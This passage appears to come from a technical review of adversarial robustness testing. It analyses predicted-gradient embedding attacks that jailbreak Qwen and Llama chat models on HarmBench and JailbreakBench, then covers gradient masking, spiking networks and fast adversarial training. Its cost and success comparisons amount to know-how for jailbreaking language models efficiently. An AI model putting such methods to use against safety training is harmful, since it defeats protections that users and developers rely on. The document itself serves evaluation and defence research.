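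The source of the speedup matters because predicted gradients fail more often. On Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted attack succeeded 47% as often as exact FGSM. If it had skipped the backward pass but still run the whole forward pass, it would have been two or three times as fast as exact FGSM and achieved between 0.94 and 1.4 times as many successes per second, a small gain at best. Most of the measured advantage on this model depends on the early exit.

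### Why the 7B model ran faster than the 4B one

Exact FGSM produced 7.4 perturbed inputs a second on Llama-2-7B and only 5.1 on Qwen3-4B, although the Llama model has nearly twice as many weights and needs nearly twice as much arithmetic per token. The amount of arithmetic therefore can't have determined the speed. For a 100-token prompt, three passes through Llama-2-7B take about 4.2 trillion operations. Ciosek and colleagues ran their token-level attacks on A100 processors, which have a rated peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the embedding attacks used the same hardware, the arithmetic would take 13 milliseconds at that peak, but an FGSM example took 135 milliseconds. For Qwen3-4B, the arithmetic would take about 8 milliseconds, but an example took 196.

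A likely explanation is that the graphics processor spent most of its time waiting for software. *The Framework Tax* (2023) describes this problem for models that process small inputs. The main processor has to prepare and launch each operation on the graphics processor, which takes roughly the same time regardless of the operation's size. With small inputs, the graphics processor finishes each operation before the next one is ready. For BERT-Base, an older language model, smaller batches required less arithmetic but didn't run faster once this overhead dominated.

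In that situation, running time depends more on the number of operations than on their size. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and Qwen3-4B has 36, so Llama-2-7B launches fewer operations. Layer count alone would make Qwen3-4B about 13% slower, but it took 45% longer per example. Qwen3-4B also has extra normalisation steps inside each attention layer, and the chat system's markers may have made its prompts longer. Nobody has measured these effects separately, so this explanation is a guess.

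If the hardware was mostly idle, processing several prompts together would speed up both attacks. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) tested text generation on small devices and found that raising the batch size from 32 to 128 prompts increased a Llama model's throughput from 184 to 558 tokens a second, although each batch took longer and used more memory. Generating text differs from computing a gradient, so the attacks might not speed up by the same amount.

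Larger batches could speed up both attacks. For a rough estimate, assume that they let the A100 reach 40% of its peak and that prompts have 100 tokens. Exact FGSM on Qwen2.5-3B, without weight gradients, needs about 1.2 trillion operations per example, so it could produce about 100 examples a second. That is more than the 73.4 that Ciosek and colleagues measured with predicted gradients. With the same batching, the predicted attack could reach about 800 a second, eight times as many as exact FGSM.

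The predicted attack would probably use less memory. It has no backward pass, so it doesn't need to store each layer's intermediate results, and larger batches would fit on the same processor. Ciosek and colleagues don't give the batch size for the embedding attacks. A better comparison would run each attack at its fastest batch size.

### No successes on two models in JailbreakBench

Predicted gradients did much worse on JailbreakBench. With them, FGSM, FGM, FGSM with a random start, and PGD with two, five or ten steps all scored 0% on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B. With exact gradients, FGSM scored 4% on Qwen3-4B and 6% on Llama-2-7B, and ten-step PGD scored 30% and 26%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 50 requests per model.

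The paper gives confidence intervals of zero width for the zero scores, as if the attacks could never succeed. This is a side effect of how Ciosek and colleagues calculate the intervals. The bootstrap draws new samples of 50 from the observed results, and if all the results are failures, every new sample contains only failures too. A standard bound instead asks which true success rate p would still produce 50 failures in a row 5% of the time:

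(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 5.8%

The zeros are therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. With the exact gradient, plain FGSM scored within that range on both models, but FGSM with a random start scored 12% on Llama-2-7B.

Successful attacks per second are even harder to compare. Exact FGSM on Qwen3-4B produced about six perturbed inputs a second, so a 4% success rate gives about 0.24 successes a second. The predicted attack produced 59.4 inputs a second and would match this with a success rate of 0.4%. With a success rate that low, it would take about 750 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing one success. JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, which is too few to determine which attack yields more successes per second on this model.

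The evidence against predicted gradients is much stronger for attacks with many steps. Ten-step PGD with predicted gradients failed in all 50 attempts on Llama-2-7B. If its true success rate were 26%, the rate with exact gradients, the chance of 50 failures would be less than one in a million.

On Qwen2.5-3B, FGSM succeeded less often with predicted gradients than with exact ones, although Ciosek and colleagues say the two match within the confidence intervals. With exact gradients, it achieved 1.65 successes a second at 7.5 inputs a second, which corresponds to a success rate of 22%, or 11 out of 50. With predicted gradients, it succeeded on 2 out of 50. The intervals, about 12% to 34% for exact gradients and 0% to 10% for predicted ones, don't overlap. Ten-step PGD's success rate fell from 60% to 16% with predicted gradients. Only FGM did better with them, and chance may explain that reversal.

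Predicted FGSM on Qwen2.5-3B still had more successes per second, 3.78 compared with 1.65, because it ran about 13 times as fast. The 3.78 figure is based on two successes and has an interval from 0 to 9.5, so the advantage isn't established.

It is hard to tell from the two collections how much of an attack's success a predicted gradient preserves. On Llama-2-7B, FGSM with predicted gradients kept 83% of its success on HarmBench and none on JailbreakBench, but FGSM with exact gradients had succeeded only three times on JailbreakBench. An attacker would need to test a predictor again before relying on it for a new set of requests.

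### Ten predicted steps in the time of one exact step

A faster gradient could also let an attacker take more steps in the same time. On HarmBench, ten PGD steps with predicted gradients took somewhat less time than one FGSM step with the exact gradient on the Qwen models, and about 50% more time on Llama-2-7B. The two attacks can therefore be compared at roughly equal time per request.

| Model | Exact FGSM | Predicted PGD, 10 steps | Exact PGD, 10 steps |
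|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6%; 5.1 per second | 3.9%; 6.3 per second | 35.6%; 0.5 per second |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5%; 6.3 per second | 18.7%; 7.7 per second | 72.1%; 0.6 per second |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6%; 7.4 per second | 15.4%; 4.9 per second | 49.3%; 0.7 per second |

One step with the exact gradient succeeded more often than ten steps with predicted gradients on all three models. The difference is clear on Qwen3-4B, but it is less than twice its standard error on Qwen2.5-3B and about equal to its standard error on Llama-2-7B. An attacker with about 0.15 seconds for each request would therefore do at least as well with ordinary FGSM, and wouldn't have to fit a predictor first.

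Extra steps helped attacks that used exact gradients far more than those that used predicted ones. On Qwen2.5-3B, increasing the number of steps from one to ten raised success from 24.5% to 72.1% with exact gradients, but only from 11.6% to 18.7% with predicted ones. On Llama-2-7B, attacks with predicted gradients succeeded on 15.4% of requests with either one step or ten. On Qwen3-4B, their success rate fell from 6.8% to 3.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

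Predicted PGD still gave between 1.4 and 3.1 times as many successes per second as exact PGD with the same number of steps, because each step was much faster. On these results, though, ten predicted steps are a poor choice, since a single predicted step gives more successes per second and exact PGD breaks the most requests.

Ciosek and colleagues suggest that errors compound over the steps. How they do so depends on whether the errors change from one step to the next. Suppose that each of ten predictions has 60% of the signs right and that the mistakes are independent, so they partly cancel out. If the attacker moved each coordinate by majority vote and settled ties at random, 73% of the moves would be in the right direction, and more steps would make the attack more accurate.

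A fitted predictor's mistakes are unlikely to be independent from one step to the next. A small step usually leaves the hidden state close to where it was, so a linear map returns nearly the same prediction. If the predictor misses something specific to the prompt at the first step, it will probably miss it again at the second. Ciosek and colleagues note in their training paper that when a method uses approximate gradients directly, systematic errors become a bias that averaging doesn't remove. They correct the bias with a few exact gradients at each training step, but the attack has no such correction.

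If the predicted gradient signs never change, extra PGD steps don't help. Suppose the score is −(x − 0.6)², which is highest at x = 0.6, and the attacker starts at x = 0 with a limit of 1 and steps of 0.2. With exact gradients, PGD moves to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6, where the gradient is zero and it stops. A predictor that always returns a positive sign is right for those three steps, but PGD then continues to x = 1, where the score is −0.16. FGSM with ε = 1 reaches the same point in one step. The equal scores for one and ten predicted steps on Llama-2-7B would fit this explanation, although Ciosek and colleagues don't report how often the predicted signs changed.

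The predictor may also become less accurate as the attack proceeds. Its training data include perturbed inputs only from attacks that followed exact gradients. An attack that follows predicted gradients moves towards different points, and each bad step can take it further from the training data. Adding points from such attacks to the training data might help, but fitting the predictor would take longer.

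Step size could also account for part of the difference. Ciosek and colleagues tuned it separately for exact and predicted PGD, but they used five steps, and the best size for ten may differ. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because exact PGD had the same disadvantage and still improved.

Errors in the predicted gradient matter less in token search, which uses the gradient only to propose candidates and then selects among them by their true loss. The success rate stayed within the margin of error of the exact search or rose slightly, and successful attacks per second increased by a factor of 2 to 2.4 wherever the attack worked at all.

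### Fitting time and the break-even point

All these speeds assume that the attacker already has a predictor. Fitting one for Qwen2.5-3B took between 159 and 260 seconds in the controlled run. To find when the attacker recovers this time, divide it by the time saved on each example:

N = T / (1/r_exact − 1/r_pred)

where N is the number of examples, T is the fitting time, and r_exact and r_pred are the numbers of perturbed inputs per second with exact and predicted gradients. Ciosek and colleagues get break-even points between 1,280 and 2,113 examples, which implies a saving of about 0.124 seconds per example. The HarmBench speeds in the first table give a slightly larger saving of 0.145 seconds, and break-even points of about 1,100 and 1,800. By either calculation, the predictor pays for itself only after several times as many examples as the 294 HarmBench requests for this model.

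The formula counts predicted and exact examples equally, although predicted ones succeed less than half as often here. An attacker who needs a given number of successes can instead use successful attacks per second in the formula. On the HarmBench figures for Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted attack then breaks even after about 300 to 490 successes. At its 11.6% success rate, that takes about 2,600 to 4,200 requests, which must all resemble those used for the fit. Exact FGSM would need only about 1,200 requests for 300 successes, so the predicted attack is attractive only if suitable requests are plentiful.

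Neither calculation includes the search for good settings. Ciosek and colleagues tried six exit layers, six amounts of extra training data from perturbed inputs, and five ways of weighting those data. Without redundant combinations, this makes 156 predictors for one model. If each took 159 seconds to fit, the search would last almost seven hours, and an attacker saving 0.124 seconds per example would need about 200,000 examples to recover that time. In practice, the attacker can reuse much of the work across predictors, because one run through the model provides the hidden states at every layer. Settings that work on one model may also be good enough for the next, which would avoid most of the search.

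## What a cheap attack shows about robustness

A developer who tests a model usually wants to know how many inputs an attacker could make it fail on. A successful attack answers this for one input, because it finds a change that makes the model fail. A failed attack proves little, since a different attack might succeed on the same input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) similarly observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack works.

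Measured robustness is the share of inputs that survive every attack the tester tried. It is an upper bound on true robustness, and weak attacks leave it too high. Suppose 80 of 100 images have an adversarial example within ε, and an attack succeeds on 30 of them. Measured robustness is then 70%, but true robustness is 20%.

Uesato and colleagues call this kind of gap the model's obscurity to the attack. They define it as the average of the worst loss within ε of each input, minus the average loss on the examples that the attack finds. The gap can't be negative, and a larger test set doesn't close it. Running the same attack on 10,000 images would reduce the margin of error but give the same wrong figure of 70%.

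### Defences that fell to stronger attacks

In 2018, both teams re-tested published defences for image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all said to withstand white-box attacks, and broke six completely and one partially. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy under the original kind of test and under the stronger attack.

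| Defence | Images | Before | After | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
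| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel into a row of zeros and ones) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |

Some of the misleading figures came from attacks that take little computation. The 75% for PixelDefend is its accuracy on FGSM examples made for the undefended classifier. The original evaluation of another defence, which randomly switches off units in the network, used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged ten gradients at each one to smooth out the randomness, and cut the defence's accuracy to 9% at an ε of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031.

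A weak attack can also make a less robust model look more robust than another. Adversarial training alone gave an accuracy of about 50% on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.031. Adding thermometer encoding seemed to raise this to 80%, but under the stronger attack accuracy was only 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone. Neither team reduced the accuracy of adversarial training alone below what its designers had claimed.

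### When the exact gradient is useless

Many of these defences relied on gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Rounding is a simple way to do this. Suppose a program rounds a pixel to the nearest 0.1 and the classifier multiplies the result by 3 to get a score. A pixel of 0.42 becomes 0.4 and scores 1.2. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't alter the rounded value, so the exact gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged. But raising the pixel by 0.05 gives 0.47, which rounds to 0.5 and scores 1.5.

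Athalye and colleagues get around this with a surrogate gradient, using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the whole model, including the rounding. In the backward pass, the attacker replaces the part that lacks a useful derivative with a similar function that has one. Rounding returns roughly its input, so the attacker can replace it with the identity function, which has a derivative of 1. The surrogate gradient in the example is then 3, and FGSM with an ε of 0.05 finds the better pixel value.

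BPDA's replacement function has to be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack failed entirely on one defence and was many times less effective on another. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

BPDA and gradient prediction both replace the exact gradient, but they have opposite effects on measured robustness. BPDA takes extra time to make the attack stronger, which lowers measured robustness towards its true value. Ciosek and colleagues replace a working exact gradient with a worse one to save time. Their attack usually succeeds less often, so measured robustness goes up.

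A predictor also can't correct for masked gradients, because it is trained on them. In the rounding example, every gradient in the training data would be zero, and so would every prediction. An attacker could fit the predictor to BPDA gradients instead. Prediction might also help against a defence that randomises its gradients, since least squares averages out noise in its training data, much as Athalye and colleagues did explicitly. Ciosek and colleagues don't test either idea.

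Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- A larger ε doesn't bring more successes.

An attack with predicted gradients can appear to show the first sign on the list even when the model's own gradients are useful. On Qwen3-4B, ten predicted steps succeeded less often than one, but extra steps with exact gradients raised success sharply, so the problem was the predictor. A tester who ran only the predicted attacks couldn't have known that the predictor was at fault.

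Passing all five checks doesn't rule out masking either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat the checks as sufficient, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the checks may not cover every case.

### Spiking networks, where every gradient is a surrogate

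The units of a spiking neural network send only zeros and ones, which can save energy on suitable hardware. Each unit adds up its input over time in a number called the membrane potential, and it sends a 1 (a spike) when the potential crosses a threshold. The derivative of this step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Researchers therefore train these networks with a substitute derivative in the backward pass, and in this field "surrogate gradient" usually means that substitute. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, use

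max(0, γ − |v − V|) / γ²

where v is the membrane potential, V is the threshold and γ sets how far from the threshold the derivative stays above zero.

The value of γ determines which units an attacker can use. With γ = 1, a unit whose potential is 0.5 from the threshold has a derivative of 0.5, while a unit 1.2 away has a derivative of zero and contributes nothing to the gradient. With γ = 2, the derivatives are 0.375 and 0.2, so both units contribute. Changing γ can therefore change the network's measured robustness, even though its output stays the same.

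Attackers in this literature commonly use the same surrogate that trained the network. Schmolli and colleagues warn that this can make attacks ineffective and give a false sense of security. They train with γ = 1, but when they attack, they vary both γ and the shape of the surrogate function. They run ten-step PGD separately for each surrogate and count an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds. Running all the attacks takes several times as long as running one.

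A surrogate can also be fitted to the network under attack. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) derives one from finite differences, which query-based attacks also use. The method estimates how much a unit's output changes when its membrane potential moves a random distance up and down, then averages over distances drawn from a Gaussian distribution that matches the network's membrane potentials.

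The surrogate's role makes some claims of robustness hard to interpret. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that one family of undefended spiking networks was about as robust as several leading defences. It links this robustness to sparse gradients, which contain many zeros, and attributes part of the sparsity to the surrogate used for the spikes. If the zeros come from the surrogate, an attack that uses a different surrogate might find weaknesses that the original attack missed.

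Some defences change the membrane potentials. *MPD-SGR* (2025) adjusts their distribution during training, on the grounds that the size of the gradient depends mainly on how the potentials line up with the surrogate. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a training method that cuts the number of units near the threshold by 40%. Without this method, the network's accuracy under FGSM was 5.92%.

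Keeping potentials away from the threshold could make a network truly more robust, because a small change to the input then flips fewer spikes. But it also shrinks the surrogate gradient, which is largest near the threshold, so it could weaken the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks that use wider surrogates or no gradients can help separate the two effects. Sign agreement can't be used for this because a spiking network has no useful exact gradient to compare with.

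### Current standards and faster strong attacks

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise against using FGSM as the only attack in a test. Goodfellow, who introduced FGSM, is a co-author. The paper calls for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after learning exactly how the defence works.

Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that flags images to which a generative model assigns a low probability. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. When they modified the attack to raise that probability as well, the detector caught none of the resulting examples.

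For image classifiers, the usual starting point is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It can't replace an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defence being tested. AttackBench compares attacks by giving each the same maximum number of forward and backward passes and measuring how close its result comes to the best known one.

Strong attacks can also be made faster without reducing the compute each gradient takes. AutoAttack tries only nine target classes per image, the ones with the highest scores after the current class. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, NeurIPS 2024) proposes a better way to pick them. The method divides the score gap between the current class and another class by the length of that gap's gradient, which estimates how far the input has to move to change the answer. If class B is 2 points behind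 with a gradient of length 1, the distance is about 2. If class C is 3 points behind with a gradient of length 3, the distance is about 1, so C is the better target although its score is lower. In two of the paper's examples, the attack succeeded on the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

They then run APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the nine best targets. The table compares how many passes per image each attack needs when it runs to the end.

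| Part of the attack | AutoAttack | MALT |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | 0 | 100 |
| Untargeted APGD | 200 | 0 |
| APGD on nine targets | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| FAB, another gradient attack, on nine targets | 2,727 | 0 |
| Square, a query-based attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 9,727 | 1,900 |

Melamed and colleagues report that MALT was also five times faster than AutoAttack in practice on ImageNet, and that it broke every image AutoAttack broke, plus a few more. For measuring robustness, this is a much better tradeoff than gradient prediction offers on Qwen2.5-3B, where the attack ran about twelve times as fast but broke fewer than half as many inputs.

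Square accounts for more than half of AutoAttack's passes. It uses no gradients, so it can expose gradient masking. Melamed and colleagues found it unnecessary on well-studied robust models, but a tester with a new kind of defence has more reason to keep it.

### A fixed set of 294 prompts

Successful attacks per second is a useful measure when the supply of inputs is unlimited, but a robustness test normally counts how many inputs in a fixed set an attack succeeds on. The next table applies the HarmBench speeds and success rates for Qwen2.5-3B to the 294 HarmBench prompts. It excludes the time spent writing and judging answers.

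| Attack | Time | Prompts broken | Measured robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted FGSM | 4 seconds, plus 159 to 260 for fitting | 34 | 88% |
| Exact FGSM | 47 seconds | 72 | 76% |
| Exact PGD, 10 steps | About 8 minutes | 212 | 28% |

Predicted FGSM has by far the most successes per second, but running it longer wouldn't break more prompts. It tries every prompt in four seconds, and a second run with the same settings would produce the same perturbations.

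A tester who stopped after predicted FGSM would save little time and would report that 88% of the prompts were safe, when an eight-minute attack breaks most of them. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing power, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. By that standard, PGD's figure is the relevant one.

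Even 212 is probably too low. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the attack's success rate. On this model, going from five to ten steps raised it from 59.9% to 72.1%, so the success rate had not yet levelled off.

Predicted FGSM also ranks the models differently. Exact FGSM and ten-step exact PGD both succeeded most often on Qwen2.5-3B, whereas predicted FGSM succeeded most often on Llama-2-7B. The gap between the two models under predicted FGSM is small enough to be chance, but a developer using those results to choose between them could easily pick the less robust one.

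### Running the cheap attack first

A tester could run the faster attack on every prompt and use the slower one only where the first fails. This doesn't weaken the test, because a successful attack counts whichever gradient produced it. It's unclear how much time this would save.

Let s be the success rate of the quicker attack, and let c be its time per prompt divided by that of the slower attack. The cascade runs the slower attack only on prompts that survive the quicker one. It takes c + (1 − s) times as long as running the slower attack on every prompt, so it saves a fraction s − c of the time. On Qwen2.5-3B, predicted FGSM has s = 0.116. Compared with exact FGSM, c is 6.3/73.4, or 0.086, and the saving is 3%. Predicted FGSM takes 4.0 seconds and exact FGSM on the 260 survivors takes 41.3, for a total of 45.3 seconds instead of 46.7. With ten-step PGD as the slower attack, c is 0.008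 and the saving is 11%, or about 53 seconds out of 490.

| Model | Predicted FGSM, then exact FGSM | Predicted FGSM, then 10-step exact PGD | Exact FGSM, then 10-step exact PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −2% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 11% | 15% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 14% | 9% |

The last column uses exact FGSM as the attack that runs before PGD. On Qwen2.5-3B it saves more than the predicted version, because it removes more than twice as many prompts, and it needs no fitting. On the other two models the predicted version saves more.

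Fitting takes more time than any of these cascades saves on a set of 294 prompts. If the fit takes 159 to 260 seconds, a cascade into exact FGSM on Qwen2.5-3B would need roughly 33,000 to 54,000 prompts to make up that time. A cascade into ten-step PGD would need about 900 to 1,400, which is more realistic.

Generating and judging the model's answers also takes time. To find out which prompts survive, the tester needs answers to all 294 after the quicker attack, then to the 260 survivors after the slower one. Running only the slower attack takes 294 answers, so the cascade needs 260 extra. Even ignoring fitting time, the cascade saves time only if each extra answer takes less than about 5 milliseconds when the slower attack is exact FGSM, or 0.2 seconds when it is ten-step PGD. Large batches might bring the average below 0.2 seconds, but 5 milliseconds is unlikely for a judge that has to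 read a full answer.

### Where speed helps

Predicted gradients make more sense when there are more prompts than anyone could attack in the time available. A company with a long log of requests its model refused might have that many, but HarmBench's test set has only 320. In one hour, including 260 seconds for fitting, predicted FGSM could attack about 245,000 prompts on Qwen2.5-3B and break about 28,000 of them, if the HarmBench success rate held. Exact FGSM would attack about 23,000 and break about 5,500. Both estimates again leave out the time for answers.

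Predicted gradients are also useful for repeatedly screening one frozen model, since a predictor fitted once can be used on every later batch of similar prompts. They have no such advantage over FGSM for testing the same prompts at several values of ε, because FGSM can also reuse one exact gradient per prompt across the whole range.

It is unclear how similar later prompts have to be to the ones used to fit the predictor. Ciosek and colleagues fitted one predictor on 50 JailbreakBench requests and another on HarmBench's 80 validation requests, then used each for FGM on the 294 HarmBench prompts with the same attack settings. The attack succeeded on 20.7% of the prompts with the JailbreakBench predictor and 12.6% with the HarmBench predictor. The HarmBench predictor also did worse than the JailbreakBench predictor on JailbreakBench. A predictor fitted on one collection can evidently work on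 another, but two collections are too few to predict when it will.

In the same experiment, FGM with the exact gradient succeeded on only 18 of the HarmBench prompts (6.1%), while the JailbreakBench predictor succeeded on 61. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The result depends heavily on settings, since predicted FGM had succeeded on only 3.4% of these prompts in the main comparison. But it shows that using the exact gradient doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, and that adding a predicted-gradient attack to a test that already includes exact ones can sometimes break more prompts.

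A fast attack could also supply many varied failures to study, for instance to find which kinds of request a model handles badly. But if the predictor returns nearly the same direction for every input, the failures share one cause even though the prompts differ, and 10,000 of them may reveal little more than 100. Comparing the perturbations across prompts would show whether this is happening.

### What an evaluator should report

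An evaluator should first state the value of ε, how the test measures the perturbation's size, and whether the attacker can change embeddings or only text. A successful attack on a prompt shows a weakness only under those conditions. The evaluator should also report the number of inputs tested, along with the percentage on which the attack succeeded.

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting results input by input across all attacks. If one attack breaks five of ten prompts and another breaks the other five, each attack alone suggests 50% robustness, but together they break every prompt. A test of predicted gradients should report how many prompts only the predicted-gradient attack broke and how many only exact-gradient attacks broke. It should include PGD with exact gradients, run for enough steps that adding more makes no difference, and at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.

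Combining attacks on a language model can inflate the measured success rate, because an automatic judge can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If the judge does this for 2% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, a prompt that withstands ten attacks has an 18% chance of being counted as broken. People should therefore check a sample of the attacks judged successful, and the evaluator should also run the judge on answers to unchanged and randomly perturbed prompts for comparison.

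Reported run times should cover the whole evaluation, with separate times for fitting the predictor, producing perturbations, and generating and judging answers. An evaluator who has run only the predicted-gradient attack can report the prompts where it succeeded as robustness failures, but should list the rest as untested against exact gradients rather than as robust.

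## Adversarial training with cheap attacks

In adversarial training, a model learns to answer correctly on adversarial examples that the trainer keeps generating against it. This takes millions of examples, so an attack that needs less compute looks especially useful. Ciosek and colleagues name adversarial training as one use for their method but report no training run with predicted gradients. So the evidence comes from other low-compute attacks, mostly on small image classifiers, and from calculations of how much compute the attacks need.

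The trainer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is a training input, y is its correct label, L is the loss and δ is any change within the limit ε. Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with an attack. For each batch, the trainer finds a δ with a high loss, holds it fixed, and updates the weights to lower the loss at x + δ. Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the attack. PGD with seven steps needs seven gradients for the attack and an eighth for the update, so training takes about eight times as long as usual.

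### Getting more from each exact gradient

The backward pass that updates the weights already runs through almost the whole network, so extending it one layer to the input gives the input gradient with almost no extra computation. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use that gradient for an FGSM step on the perturbation while they update the weights. They repeat this several times on the same batch, so that the perturbation builds up, and make correspondingly fewer passes over the data. Each step uses a gradient from just before the latest weight update, so the gradient is slightly out of date. They reported training 7 to 30 times as fast as other strong methods, with robustness comparable to PGD training on CIFAR-10.

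*You Only Propagate Once* (2019), or YOPO, splits the input gradient with the chain rule:

∂L/∂x = (∂z₁/∂x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂z₁

where z₁ is the output of the first layer. The second factor takes a full backward pass, while the first takes only one layer. YOPO computes the second factor, freezes it for several steps, and recalculates only the first as the perturbation changes. The version called YOPO-3-5 takes 15 steps with three full backward passes. On CIFAR-10, it reached 87.27% accuracy on clean images and 43.04% under 20-step PGD after 299 minutes of training. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) analyses when this kind of training converges, treating the frozen factor as a source of error in the gradient.

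*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) also reduces computation by carrying perturbations over from one epoch (a full pass over the training data) to the next.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM, which most researchers had stopped using for training. They started from a random point within the limit and took one signed step of 1.25ε. They also used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, both of which were already used to speed up ordinary training. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

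| Training attack | Recipe | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | Original | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |
| Free, 8 repeats | Original | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | Faster | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Free, 8 repeats | Faster | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| FGSM, random start | Faster | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, no random start | Faster | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |

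The first two rows come from different networks and weaker test attacks, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Even so, the general recipe clearly saved more time than the faster attack did, helping to cut PGD training from 83 hours to 69 minutes. When Wong and colleagues trained each model only until it reached 45% accuracy under PGD, PGD training took 17.5 minutes and FGSM training took 6.3. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, FGSM training reached 43% in 12 hours, compared with 52 hours for the free method.

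### Catastrophic overfitting

The zero in the last row is an example of catastrophic overfitting, a term Wong and colleagues introduced. Partway through training on one-step attacks, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero. Accuracy under the training attack stays high, so the training metrics don't reveal the failure.

The model has become resistant to perturbations of one particular size. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, ran FGSM at several values of ε on a model that had collapsed during training at 8/255. The model did well against perturbations of 6/255 but badly against smaller ones of 2/255. The loss rises and then falls along the FGSM step, and the full step goes past the peak. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few "abnormal" examples, on which the attack lowers the loss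 instead of raising it, appear before the collapse.

Researchers still disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that training examples need to cover the whole permitted region, whereas plain FGSM always moves each coordinate by ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, which makes the first-order approximation more accurate, and that variety in the training examples isn't crucial.

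A short calculation shows how much shorter. Take a uniform random start, then a signed step of ε, then clipping. Half the time, a coordinate ends up at a random distance between 0 and ε from its original value, and the other half it ends up at exactly ε. Its average squared change is

½ · ε²/3 + ½ · ε² = ⅔ε²

so the perturbation is about 18% shorter than in plain FGSM. A step of 2ε always ends at the limit, which removes both the shortening and the variety. Wong and colleagues tried that step size and got 0% accuracy under PGD.

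The length explanation looks incomplete, because N-FGSM trains robust models on the standard datasets with longer perturbations than FGSM's. It uses more noise and doesn't clip the result. With noise of up to 2ε per coordinate and a step of ε, the average squared change per coordinate is 4ε²/3 + ε², so the perturbation is about 1.5 times as long.

A random start also has limits. At ε = 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.24% accuracy under PGD for training with a random start and 30.65% for training with ten-step PGD. The paper's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

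λ · [1 − cosine of the gradients at x and at x + η]

where η is random noise within the limit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the gradient points the same way throughout the permitted region, one step is nearly as good as many. The disadvantage is that training has to differentiate through the input gradient itself, which takes a lot of computation.

### Fast methods on equal terms

Published results are hard to compare because researchers use different networks and training schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each three times on the same network for 100 epochs. These are some of their CIFAR-10 averages, with robustness measured by accuracy under AutoAttack.

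| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
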